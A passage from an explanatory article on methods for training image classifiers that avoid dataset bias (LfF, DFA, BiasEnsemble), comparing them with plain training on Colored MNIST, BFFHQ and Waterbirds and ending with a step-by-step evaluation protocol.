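With two equally common classes and a bias-free ratio of 5%, the magnitude is 0.83 for both values, so the prevalence is 1 at any threshold below 0.83. At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of only 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large photo collection, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk rating in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk assessments.

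Suppose red digits are nearly always zeros but the other colours are unrelated to the digit. If 8% of the digits are red, the remaining 92% neither fit the bias nor conflict with it, and Kuang and colleagues call these samples *bias-neutral*. A biased model can learn shape from them, so it classifies them well. LfF therefore gives them low weights, although they are the best source of information about shape. The table gives accuracy on a balanced Colored MNIST test set after training on four kinds of data.

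| Training data | Plain training | LfF | DFA | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias, high prevalence | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Strong bias, low prevalence | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| Weak bias, low prevalence | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 84.1% |

The three methods help only in the first row, which is the usual benchmark. In the other rows they lose between 7 and 27 points. The proposed remedy shuffles patches of each image when training the biased model, so that it can't learn shape. This raised LfF's score to 93.2% on the unbiased digits. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, it raised the score only from 52.0% to 57.3%, still below the 67.9% from plain training. The remedy also requires knowing that the core feature is a shape.

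COCO and COMPAS are only two examples, and a bias with low prevalence can still matter to the people it affects. But Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on ordinary benchmarks after raising the share of bias-free images to 20%. They chose all settings by the Align-Conflict score. The second figure in each cell is the best result from LfF, DFA and BiasEnsemble, and taking the best of three slightly favours the debiasing methods.

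| Bias-free ratio | Colored MNIST, plain / best of three | BFFHQ, plain / best of three | Waterbirds, plain / best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.6 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 73.1 | 64.2 / 66.6 |
| 5% | 81.6 / 88.7 | 89.4 / 85.1 | 73.2 / 74.4 |
| 20% | 92.8 / 92.0 | 95.5 / 91.0 | 79.2 / 78.0 |

At 20%, plain training is ahead on all three datasets. On BFFHQ it is ahead even at 0.5%, though by less than a point. The large gains from debiasing are on Colored MNIST, where the bias is a simple colour. A practitioner who doesn't know how strong the bias is, or whether there is one, should therefore treat plain training as a serious alternative.

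### A test protocol

1. Write down what the label means, then collect bias-free test images from places where the suspected correlation fails. Aim for several hundred and label them by the core feature. If nobody can name a likely bias, use images from a different source, such as another hospital.
2. Lock these images away until the end. If some bias-free images are available for choosing settings, keep them separate from the test images.
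3. Fix the selection rule and a short list of settings before training. Give plain training the same rule and the same number of attempts.
4. Plant a known bias in a copy of the training data, such as a faint watermark, at about the suspected bias-free ratio. Run the whole procedure on it, including the selection rule. Then run it on a copy where the watermark is random, to see how much accuracy the method costs when it has no planted bias to remove.
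5. Train the chosen settings from at least three random starting points and test each network once.
6. Report accuracy on bias-free and bias-aligned images separately, with intervals and the number of images in each group. With two classes, bias-free accuracy well above 50% together with bias-aligned accuracy well below it means that the network has reversed the bias.
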